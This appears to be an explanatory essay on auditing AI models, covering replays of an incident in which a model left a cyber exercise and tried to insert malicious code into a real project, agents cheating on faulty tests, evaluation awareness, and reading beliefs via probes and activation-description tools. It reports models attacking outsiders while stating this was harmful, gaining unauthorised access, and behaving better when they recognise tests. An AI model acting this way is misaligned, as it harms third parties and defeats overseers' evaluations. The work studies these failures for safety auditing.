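Vaid's method is a good template for a map. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size and predicted a range for each result, so the data could contradict the predictions. At first, 22% of the submissions flagged as cheats by an automatic detector weren't cheats, so AI readers that weren't told the experimental condition reviewed every flagged submission. The main limitation is that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

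### Replaying a security incident

Telling a model more about its situation doesn't always change what it does. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them internet access and a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 left the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The attempt did no harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

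In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools, so that nothing the model did could reach the outside world. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers stopped the original run just before the attack, edited the summary and let the model continue. They made as many as 16 edits, which suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

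The researchers also asked the model directly about the situation. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet it went ahead with the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

For this model in this situation, a prohibition had a large effect on the attack rate, but facts about the victim had none. The model frequently attacked in circumstances where it said that doing so would harm real people, as did five of the other six models in the comparison. This gap between answers and actions matters for auditors because a direct question is itself a context. A model's answers to an ethics questionnaire may predict little about what it does halfway through a difficult task.

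To find out whether the problem was limited to one incident, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios with the models' cybersecurity safeguards turned off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at most 1% for the other four.

Models can have similarly low attack rates for different reasons. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the reasons it wrote for stopping were mostly practical obstacles. Claude Opus 5 delivered an attack in 1% of runs, and when it stopped, the reasons it wrote were mostly that attacking was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's rate could therefore rise if attacking became easier, so a better map would include the difficulty of the attack as a factor.

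### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Repeated runs also show whether a model fails in the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues split the error on a question into two parts and then calculate the share due to variance across a set of questions:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{\sum \text{variance}}{\sum \text{error}}$$

For a yes-or-no failure, we can count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. A model that fails with probability $p$ then has squared bias $p^2$, variance $p(1-p)$ and total error $p$, so the share of the error due to variance is $1-p$. In the replays, Mythos 5 attacked every time when it had only the 16 factual edits, so none of the error was variance. With the prohibition added, $p$ fell to 0.12 and the share rose to 88%. In a single context like this, the share gives the same information as the failure rate. It is more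 useful when there are several ways to fail, because it can distinguish a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time.

The result also depends on what the auditors compare. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so the code varied a lot even though the violation was the same. Auditors looking for a hidden goal should compare outcomes, because a model might reach the same goal by many routes.

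Consistent failure could come from a hidden goal but doesn't require one, as the payment agent showed. Training that rewards the wrong thing can also produce it. Hägele and colleagues distinguish between a model departing from its training objective and the objective itself departing from what developers intended. They believe their tasks involved little of the second problem, but expect it to dominate in capable models when the objective is badly specified. Their results therefore offer little reassurance about a model that has learned to do exactly what a faulty grader rewards.

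Inconsistent failure is only weak evidence against a goal, and an average over many contexts can hide one where the model fails every time. Suppose a model fails at random 5% of the time in 999 contexts and every time in one other. About 93% of its total error is variance, even though it fails consistently in the last context. Auditors should therefore calculate the split between bias and variance for each context separately.

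RobertM's essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* similarly objects that a high share of variance doesn't show that a model will never coherently pursue a harmful goal. In the discussion, the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they measured and that they had overstated some implications. But they maintained that bad behaviour would be better if it varied between attempts, since a model would then be less likely to pursue the same bad goal each time.

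*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions why longer reasoning goes with more variance. The Anthropic researchers compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question and found that the longer ones varied more, even though accuracy was similar. The critique suggests the questions could be the cause, since a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. That would undermine a conclusion about how models think, but auditors could still use the length of a model's reasoning to predict how erratic its errors will be.

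The split also helps in choosing a remedy. If a model makes a bad decision 12% of the time, independently on each attempt, a majority vote of three attempts is wrong about 4% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the model makes the same bad decision every time, and it is hard to use for irreversible actions.

### Many goals fit the same map

Even a complete map of behaviour doesn't determine a goal. The payment agent only adds up cues, but its decisions would also fit an agent that wants to prevent fraud and has a blind spot, or one that wants to let fraud through without getting caught.

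Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without assumptions about how rational the agent is. They describe an agent as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour, $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. It is also possible to define an opposite planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

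$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so an agent that competently pursues a reward behaves exactly like one that pursues the opposite reward and always gets it backwards. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help much, because adding two minus signs hardly makes a description longer.

The problem becomes easier if the agent always acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It might value only $x$, or it might also value another square, $y$, a little less. Moving the walls so that $x$ is far away and $y$ is close can reveal which is true. Doubling all the rewards or adding a constant to them never changes what the agent does, so some ambiguity remains, but it doesn't affect predictions.

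Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can decide where every action leads can find an agent's rewards in few experiments. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, eliminating half of the candidates each time, until only the best and worst states remain. For each other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives the state's value. One experiment can test many states at once, so about 30 experiments would be enough to measure 1,000 states to within a thousandth of the full range.

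Auditors of language models don't have this much control, and the models don't always act optimally, so auditors need a theory of how a model's behaviour relates to its reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any such theory will be partly wrong, and that under most such theories several rewards fit the same behaviour. They are concerned with inferring people's preferences, but the difficulty is worse for a model that has only heuristics, because inverse reinforcement learning assumes that there is a reward and would still find one.

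Even knowing an AI's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that always does what it expects to work best, and that correctly understands the effects of its actions in the settings where it has been observed. The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original population, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. B works for all of them and A works for half. In the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. Then every patient starts taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy, and the problem is to predict which treatment the AI will choose.

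The answer depends on what the AI believes about the 60% whose blood pressure has changed. If it believes that B now works for none of them and A works for all of them, it expects B to help 40% of patients overall and A to help 80%. If it believes the reverse, it expects B to help everyone and A to help only 20%. Both beliefs fit everything the observers have seen.

In this example, observers can rule out A only if

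$$P_B(\text{healthy, works}) + P_A(\text{healthy, fails}) > 1$$

where "healthy" refers to blood pressure in the original population. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If 95% of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure and the treatments had worked equally well in them, the sum would be about 1.43, and the observers could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A. Prediction works when the new situation was already common in the old one.

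Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible predictions, which is another reason to vary many factors. But Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can't rule out any action if the agent learns only that something will change and not how. The same is true if the agent pursues a hidden goal whose relation to the intended one is unknown. If the agent might not be rational, the range of possible behaviour is only wider.

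### Predicting without a goal

Auditors can often predict behaviour within the range of contexts they have tested without assuming the model has a goal. Vaid's results are easier to predict from the record, the labels and the warnings than from a goal. If the agents simply wanted to pass the visible tests, they should have cheated when alone. They may not have known how until they saw a teammate's code, but that doesn't explain why reversing the acceptance, which left the code in view, still reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. One could add a desire for the team's approval, then a weaker desire to heed warnings, and so on until the theory fitted, but it would then have as many parts as the map and predict nothing more.

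Outside the tested range, attributing a goal to the model is more useful than mapping its behaviour. If Mythos 5 attacked because it was strongly driven to complete its task, we would expect it to attack more often when practical obstacles disappear, even if no test has varied them. A map that doesn't include obstacles gives no basis for that prediction. But the goal is still a guess, and the model's response to the explicit prohibition shows that completing the task wasn't all that mattered.

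Auditors can use such guesses to choose their next tests. If two candidate goals fit all the results so far, auditors learn the most from a context where the two predict different behaviour. Amin and Singh prove that a similar strategy, always choosing the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining possibilities, needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. A candidate goal can be useful even if it is false. But auditors shouldn't choose the most plausible goal that fits the map and rely on it in situations unlike any they have tested, because its rivals fit the map equally well.

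### Models that recognise a test

One important factor is hard to vary. Evaluation awareness is a model's internal or stated recognition that it is being tested. If a model recognises most tests and behaves better during them, the auditors' results don't apply to deployment. Let $q$ be the share of tests that the model recognises, $a$ its failure rate in those tests and $u$ its failure rate in the others. The auditors measure

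$$r = qa + (1-q)u$$

but the rate that matters in deployment may be closer to $u$. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails in them. If it fails in 1% of all tests, it fails in 10% of the ones it doesn't recognise. A clean run is affected too. If a model recognises 99% of 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those, only 100 tests provide evidence about how it acts unaware. With no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3%, not 0.03%.

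In Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 scenarios, Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. In the replays, this suspicion generally led models not to attack, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

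How often a model says it may be in a test is also an unreliable measure of how often it suspects one. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but it identified one in 45% when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have had a suspicion that it didn't write down. Outputs alone can't show which explanation is right, but researchers can look for unspoken awareness in the model's activations.

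A model can also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that anyone is judging its conduct. It could then behave worse in tests than in deployment, because it might do things that it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their analysis of the replays.

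Even so, they advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously when a model believes that nothing is real, because it may believe this in the real world too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

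Auditors can treat test awareness as another factor in the map by adding and removing signs of a test, such as an implausibly convenient file or an invented company. If the failure rate changes, they know that their ordinary results depend on whether the model detects a test. If it stays the same, detecting a test may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have detected one in every version. Recordings of real work would be more convincing, but auditors would still have to simulate responses once the model did something that wasn't in the recording.

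## The case for reading a model's beliefs without knowing its goals

A model can believe that it is being tested, that an invoice is genuine, or that a server belongs to a stranger, even if it has no goal. If researchers could read such beliefs reliably, they could learn a lot about a model without knowing its goals.

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that beliefs are the best target for interpretability. Ruthenis reasons that a capable model needs a world model, an internal account of its surroundings and how they change. Many parts of the network have to read this account, so it will settle into a consistent format. Researchers who work out the format can decode the whole account at once, whereas they would have to decode drives and heuristics one by one, because each can have its own makeshift internals. Safety measures could then refer to facts,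 such as whether a supplier received its money, and not just to appearances, such as whether a screen shows "paid".

Ruthenis hopes that decoding a model's world model would be enough to align it. Developers could train the model to aim at a concept they had found there, use that concept as the target in Wentworth's plan, or discard everything except the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it. All three options require almost perfect decoding. Monitoring a model requires less accurate decoding, but it still depends on each step of the argument being roughly right.

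### Does a capable model need a world model?

The term "world model" is loose. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. A world model only has to capture what matters for its purpose. In Ruthenis's example, an AI that drives a car can ignore planes in the sky but should notice heavy clouds, because rain affects the road.

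Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 to have proved that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They showed only that the best and simplest regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. A regulator that does the same thing in every state meets this condition, so it would count as a "model" too.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, proves a stronger version, often called the "gooder regulator" theorem. The regulator first receives some information $X$ about the state of the world, $S$, and stores a summary of it. Later information determines which task it faces, and then it acts. The summary must be equivalent to $P(S \mid X)$, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign after seeing $X$, under four conditions:

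- The regulator acts optimally.
- Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to store some of it.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as possible.
- The possible tasks are so varied that any difference between two sets of probabilities changes the best action in at least one task.

Suppose the tasks depend only on whether an invoice is fraudulent. If two invoices each have a 30% chance of being fraudulent, the best action is always the same for both, so storing a difference between them would waste space. If one has a 30% chance and the other 40%, the regulator must distinguish them, because it might later have to decide whether to pay for a check that is worthwhile only when the chance of fraud is above 35%.

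*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the original theorem and its simpler repairs imply nothing about internal structure. Wentworth's version does imply something about it, because it constrains what the regulator stores. But his theorem assumes the regulator is optimal and stores only the minimum it needs, and no real network meets either condition. His theorem also doesn't cover the payment agent, because that agent decides immediately and only ever has one task.

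Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result for agents that are competent but not perfect. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities governing the environment never change. The agent receives goals made up of at most $n$ steps. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If $P$ is the probability that an action leads from one particular state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

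$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, the error is at most 10.5 percentage points for goals of up to 51 steps and 3.3 points for goals of up to 501. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit at 501 steps is 0.21 points. This is about twice the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and stay within the limit. The guarantee is therefore weak for rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

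Richens and colleagues obtain the estimate by offering the agent choices. Suppose a stiff button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent must press it 100 times, but first it commits to one of two outcomes, that the door opens at most $r$ times or that it opens more than $r$ times. A competent agent chooses "more than 10" when $r$ is 10 and "at most 60" when $r$ is 60. It switches at about $r = 30$, and this switching point gives an estimate of the probability without anyone looking inside the agent.

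The researchers tried this in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model was still fairly accurate on average. Its error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents mastered goals of greater length $n$.

The theorem applies to any architecture, so a bag of heuristics that handled enough long tasks would also have to contain this information. Later work relaxes the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see their whole environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent perform well on average.

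Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. They also don't show that an agent uses its world model to plan, and a network could behave as if the door opens 30% of the time without storing that number anywhere. The method estimates the true probabilities, but auditors often want to know where the agent is mistaken. To recover the agent's own beliefs, they must also assume that it acts almost optimally given those beliefs.

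### One world model or many pieces

Researchers can decode a world model all at once only if its facts share a format. Early experiments with editing facts were discouraging. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes how researchers edited GPT-J, an open model from 2021, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Ruthenis adds that edits to facts about cheese didn't carry over to particular kinds of cheese.

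These failures suggest that the model stored related facts separately, although the researchers may have changed one route to a fact and missed others. Either way, someone who reads a belief in one place could overlook a conflicting record elsewhere. GPT-J is also far less capable than current models, and Ruthenis thinks a unified world model may become useful only at higher levels of capability.

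The main argument for unity is that different parts of life affect each other. An AI that plays chess and argues with people could keep separate models of the two activities if they never overlapped. But if it argues with its opponent during a game, the argument may distract them, and their moves may reveal how they think. A central planner would need access to both kinds of information, because there is no way to tell in advance which facts will matter.

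This argument is weakest for models with no central planner, where reading beliefs would be most useful as an alternative to finding a goal. Heuristics can also benefit from a shared world model. A rule as simple as "refuse if this feature is present" can produce sophisticated behavior if the feature is abstract, such as "the supplier is lying". But each heuristic needs only a few features, so heuristics alone create less pressure for a model to connect all its features.

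*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicts that agents will have patchy knowledge. It considers agents that choose their actions based only on the current state and the goal. Unless such an agent is perfect, it will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. It can still do well on many other goals while being completely wrong about parts of the environment that those goals don't involve. The paper therefore tests one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. Its procedure compares the result with the true probability, so it can confirm that an agent's belief is right only when auditors already know the answer.

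A fact is also more likely to be stored in a common format if many parts of the network read it. Training adjusts the part that writes a piece of information together with the part that reads it, so the two could develop a code that no other part uses. If a hundred parts read the same fact, changing its code would disrupt all of them. If only one part reads it, as with a reference number that triggers a backdoor, nothing favors a common format. A general decoder might therefore miss the facts behind the rarest failures.

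### Whether people would recognize the concepts

Even a unified world model would be hard to read if its concepts were unlike ours. Like Wentworth's plan, Ruthenis's argument relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is based on the idea that useful concepts mostly reflect the structure of the world rather than the mind that learns them. A cup of tea contains a vast number of molecules, but for most purposes all we need to know about their motion is the temperature, which anyone can measure from a small sample. If the hypothesis is right, capable learners of all kinds will find such summaries.

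Nayebi proves a limited version of this. If two agents perform almost perfectly on the same tests and make no unnecessary distinctions, they must make the same distinctions wherever the tests depend on them, though each may encode them differently. But AI models and people haven't faced the same tests, and Nayebi notes that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes a distinction its tasks never test.

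Ruthenis acknowledges that there are many useful ways to divide up the world. You can group people by ethnicity, profession or political movement, but you can't reconstruct the concept of a mathematician from a list of ethnic groups. A commenter objected that a model could therefore have several concepts that roughly match one of ours, and that its training would influence which concepts it left out. Another commenter was optimistic about finding concepts of simple objects like chairs, but very pessimistic about finding human values.

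These objections are a bigger problem for finding human values than for monitoring ordinary facts. "This bank account belongs to the supplier" is more abstract than "this is a chair", but people can check plenty of clear examples of it.

### What counts as a belief

Observers can easily attribute beliefs too freely. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says that biologists describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, even though the biologists' own models of the bacteria are simple dynamical ones. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates. But these beliefs may be trivial and depend partly on the observer's choice of interpretation.

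A safety claim needs a stricter definition of belief. Suppose an agent receives an email saying that a supplier has a new bank account. A probe might detect the new account in the agent's activations, and an intervention might show that the agent uses this information to summarize the email. But if the agent suspects a scam and sends the money to the old account, it doesn't treat the email's claim as true. Researchers who looked only at the summary would wrongly conclude that the agent believed the email.

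Chalmers observes that many philosophical theories explain what an internal state represents by the information the state carries, how the system uses it, or both. Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to what it represents. A model that represents "the payment goes through" might expect this, want it, or just imagine it.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a representation can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

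- **Accuracy:** it is mostly correct on subjects the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** it is logically consistent and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to output, and generally performs better when it is correct.

Accuracy isn't enough because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, can coincide with truth in the test data. In one set of experiments, probes for truth were over 80% accurate on common facts but only 40% to 60% accurate once the researchers included sentences with "not". Uniformity matters most to auditors, who want to read beliefs about questions they can't answer themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from one study, where the direction in the activations that distinguished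 true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences.

### The diamond and the camera

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center introduced it in 2021 with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts the effects of possible actions, including what a camera in the vault will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might represent the theft internally, but people watching the camera would still see a diamond.

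Developers could train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the AI's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases where they think they know the answer. An honest reporter would answer from the AI's own information about the diamond. Another kind of reporter would predict what a person would conclude from the camera footage. The two would give the same answers as long as the footage isn't misleading.

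Mistakes in the training data favor the reporter that imitates people. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, and in 10 of them a thief has fooled the people who provide the answers. The honest reporter matches their answers 9,990 times, and the imitator matches them every time. If the developers remove the 10 examples, the two reporters tie, and training will favor whichever is easier to learn. That could still be the imitator, especially if the AI understands people well but represents diamonds in an unfamiliar way.

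A model may also have no knowledge to report. Cifuentes notes that if an agent's goals concern only what it observes, it can act optimally without knowing the underlying world. For example, an AI trained only to keep a diamond on the screen may have no reason to track the real diamond.

Ruthenis thinks a fully decoded world model would solve the problem, because researchers could look up the diamond in it directly. This would work only if they could identify the model's concept of the diamond without relying on the same human answers. Another approach is to check whether the image of the diamond came about in the usual way, which doesn't require decoding any beliefs.

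### Same beliefs, opposite decisions

Even a perfect reading of a model's beliefs wouldn't show what it will do. Suppose the payment agent also estimates the probability of fraud, $F$, and adds $wF$ to its score. For an urgent request from a stranger with logging off, the original score is 1. If $F$ is 0.9, the decision depends on $w$:

| Weight on fraud, $w$ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.7 | Reject |
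| 0 | 1 | Approve |
| 3 | 3.7 | Approve |

The agent with a weight of −3 avoids fraud, and the agent with a weight of 3 favors it, although both have the same estimate. An agent with a weight of 0 has the estimate but doesn't use it in the decision, so the estimate isn't a belief in the stricter sense unless the agent uses it elsewhere. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as they help someone who wants to tell the truth. Claude Mythos 5 similarly went ahead with its attack in replays where, if asked, it usually said the attack would cause harm.

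A model's beliefs can settle some safety questions even when its goals are unknown. An agent that approves a fraudulent request was fooled if it estimated the probability of fraud at 0.02. If its estimate was 0.9, it approved the request despite believing it was probably fraudulent, and it is being dishonest if it then tells its supervisor that the request looked genuine. Auditors could also use a model's beliefs to discard results from test runs in which it recognized the test.

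A company could block every payment for which $F$ is above 0.5. This rule would stop all three agents without anyone knowing their weights, and it would also block new kinds of scam that an agent recognizes as fraud. It wouldn't stop a scam that fools the agent, and it would fail if the reading of $F$ were wrong.

Ruthenis later proposed avoiding the agent altogether. *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes building a powerful world model that people can read and that has no decision-maker attached. The method would search for the shortest description of a large and varied body of data, with length measured in a language people understand, such as Python. A huge table of unexplained numbers would count as long, so the search should favor concepts built up in simple steps.

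The plan is far from complete. Ruthenis thinks the theory of learning abstractions from suitable data is well developed, but has only preliminary ideas about how to divide raw data into suitable datasets automatically. The process that builds the world model could also develop its own aims, which Ruthenis recognizes as a serious difficulty. Even if the plan succeeds, it won't reveal what existing models believe.

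## Reading beliefs out of activations

A company that wants to block every payment its agent estimates to be fraudulent has to find that estimate in the agent's activations. Researchers can use a probe to look for one property at a time, or use newer tools that describe an activation in words. With either method, getting a reading is much easier than showing that it is correct.

### Training and testing a probe

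Suppose investigators have classified 2,000 past invoices as fraudulent or genuine. Finding out whether the payment agent represents the difference takes five steps:

1. Run the agent on each invoice and record its activations, $x$, at one layer and position.
2. Train a classifier to predict the investigators' labels from the activations for some of the invoices.
3. Test the classifier on the remaining invoices.
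4. Train the same kind of classifier on a control task, whose labels the agent can't have learned.
5. Edit the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour follows.

A linear probe computes

$$p(\text{fraud}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where training sets the direction $w$ and the constant $b$. A small neural network can pick up more complicated patterns, but it is also more likely to work out the answer itself when the agent hasn't done so.

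John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this problem. For the invoices, a researcher could toss a coin for each supplier and label all of its invoices "heads" or "tails". The agent knows nothing about the coin, so a probe that predicts the labels must have memorised them. The useful figure is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

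Suppose a small network scores 97% on fraud and 93% on coin tosses, so its selectivity is only 4 points. A linear probe that scores 95% on fraud and 60% on coin tosses has a selectivity of 35 points, which is better evidence that the agent represents something related to fraud.

A probe that passes the control task might still be detecting a property other than fraud. If most of the fraudulent invoices came from new suppliers, a probe that detected new suppliers would also pass. Testing the probe on genuine invoices from new suppliers and fraudulent invoices from old ones would expose the mistake.

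In the last step, researchers add a multiple of $w$ to the activations. If this makes the agent reject invoices it would otherwise pay, and adding a random vector of the same size doesn't, the agent's decision depends on something along $w$. The Craftax probes failed this step.

### The Othello board

The best-known early success came from the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Small nonlinear probes recovered the state of the squares with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for probes on a network with random weights. When the researchers edited the activations to flip a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to ones legal on the altered board.

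Linear probes did much worse, with error rates above 20%, so the model seemed to store the board in a complicated form. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". The earlier probes had failed because they used the wrong concepts, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a belief.

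*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) added evidence that the model works out the board using many narrow rules. A model can have beliefs that researchers can read and edit even if it doesn't use a single algorithm to form them. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because the rules of the game determine the correct label for every square.

### Turning an activation into English

A probe answers one question that someone chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give the full procedure for Anthropic's method, which needs neither a question nor labels:

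1. Run the model on some text, record an activation $h$ from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
2. Put $h$ into a fixed prompt in place of the vector for one token. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, reads this prompt and writes four or five short snippets of text.
3. Give only this text to the reconstructor, a second copy that keeps just the layers up to the one $h$ came from. It outputs a new vector, $\hat{h}$.
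4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

Unmodified copies produce nonsense because a language model doesn't normally receive an activation in place of a word. So the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries as guesses at what a language model would be "thinking about" where each text stopped. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to this style. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

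The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### False descriptions that reconstruct well

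This training does not check whether a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. A false description can do this, just as a visitor can find a house that the neighbours call "the haunted house" even though it has no ghosts.

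A true and informative description can also earn no reward. Because all the vectors have length 1, the error of a guess $u$ is $\lVert h - u \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,h \cdot u$. If $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that a description fits, the smallest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average of these directions is zero, so the expected error is 2. A description that correctly rules out up and down leaves left and right, whose average is also zero. The expected error is therefore still 2, although the description has eliminated half of the possibilities.

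They also checked the descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Even so, a separate model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the passage was about someone's real name, but it gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

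These percentages count claims that the text doesn't support, and some of those claims may still be correct about the model's beliefs. If a model silently suspected a trick, for example, a correct description of that suspicion would count as unsupported. But the descriptions include made-up names so often that they deserve little trust when nobody can check them.

More training may not help. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant in Anthropic's models.

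The reconstructor is unreliable for checking single claims. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one released system. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor matched an activation to its own description rather than to a description of another activation. When the alternative was the same description with one claim replaced by a false one, it matched the activation to the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result could be due to chance. Denamganaï also treated the original descriptions as true, although they probably contained errors.

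Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions are more reliable about general themes than about details, and that claims which recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Removing a true claim also tends to damage the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that a claim can matter more to the reconstruction than to the original model.

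Another remedy is to reward truth directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a judge that rewarded claims supported by the text and penalised false ones. Using the judge for fifty rounds at the end of training substantially improved accuracy, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague.

### Whether the descriptions help an auditor

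Descriptions of a model's activations can reveal information that the model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all 32 phrasings of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This suggests that its activations contained information it didn't use when asked directly, although a verbalizer can also draw inferences that go beyond the activation.

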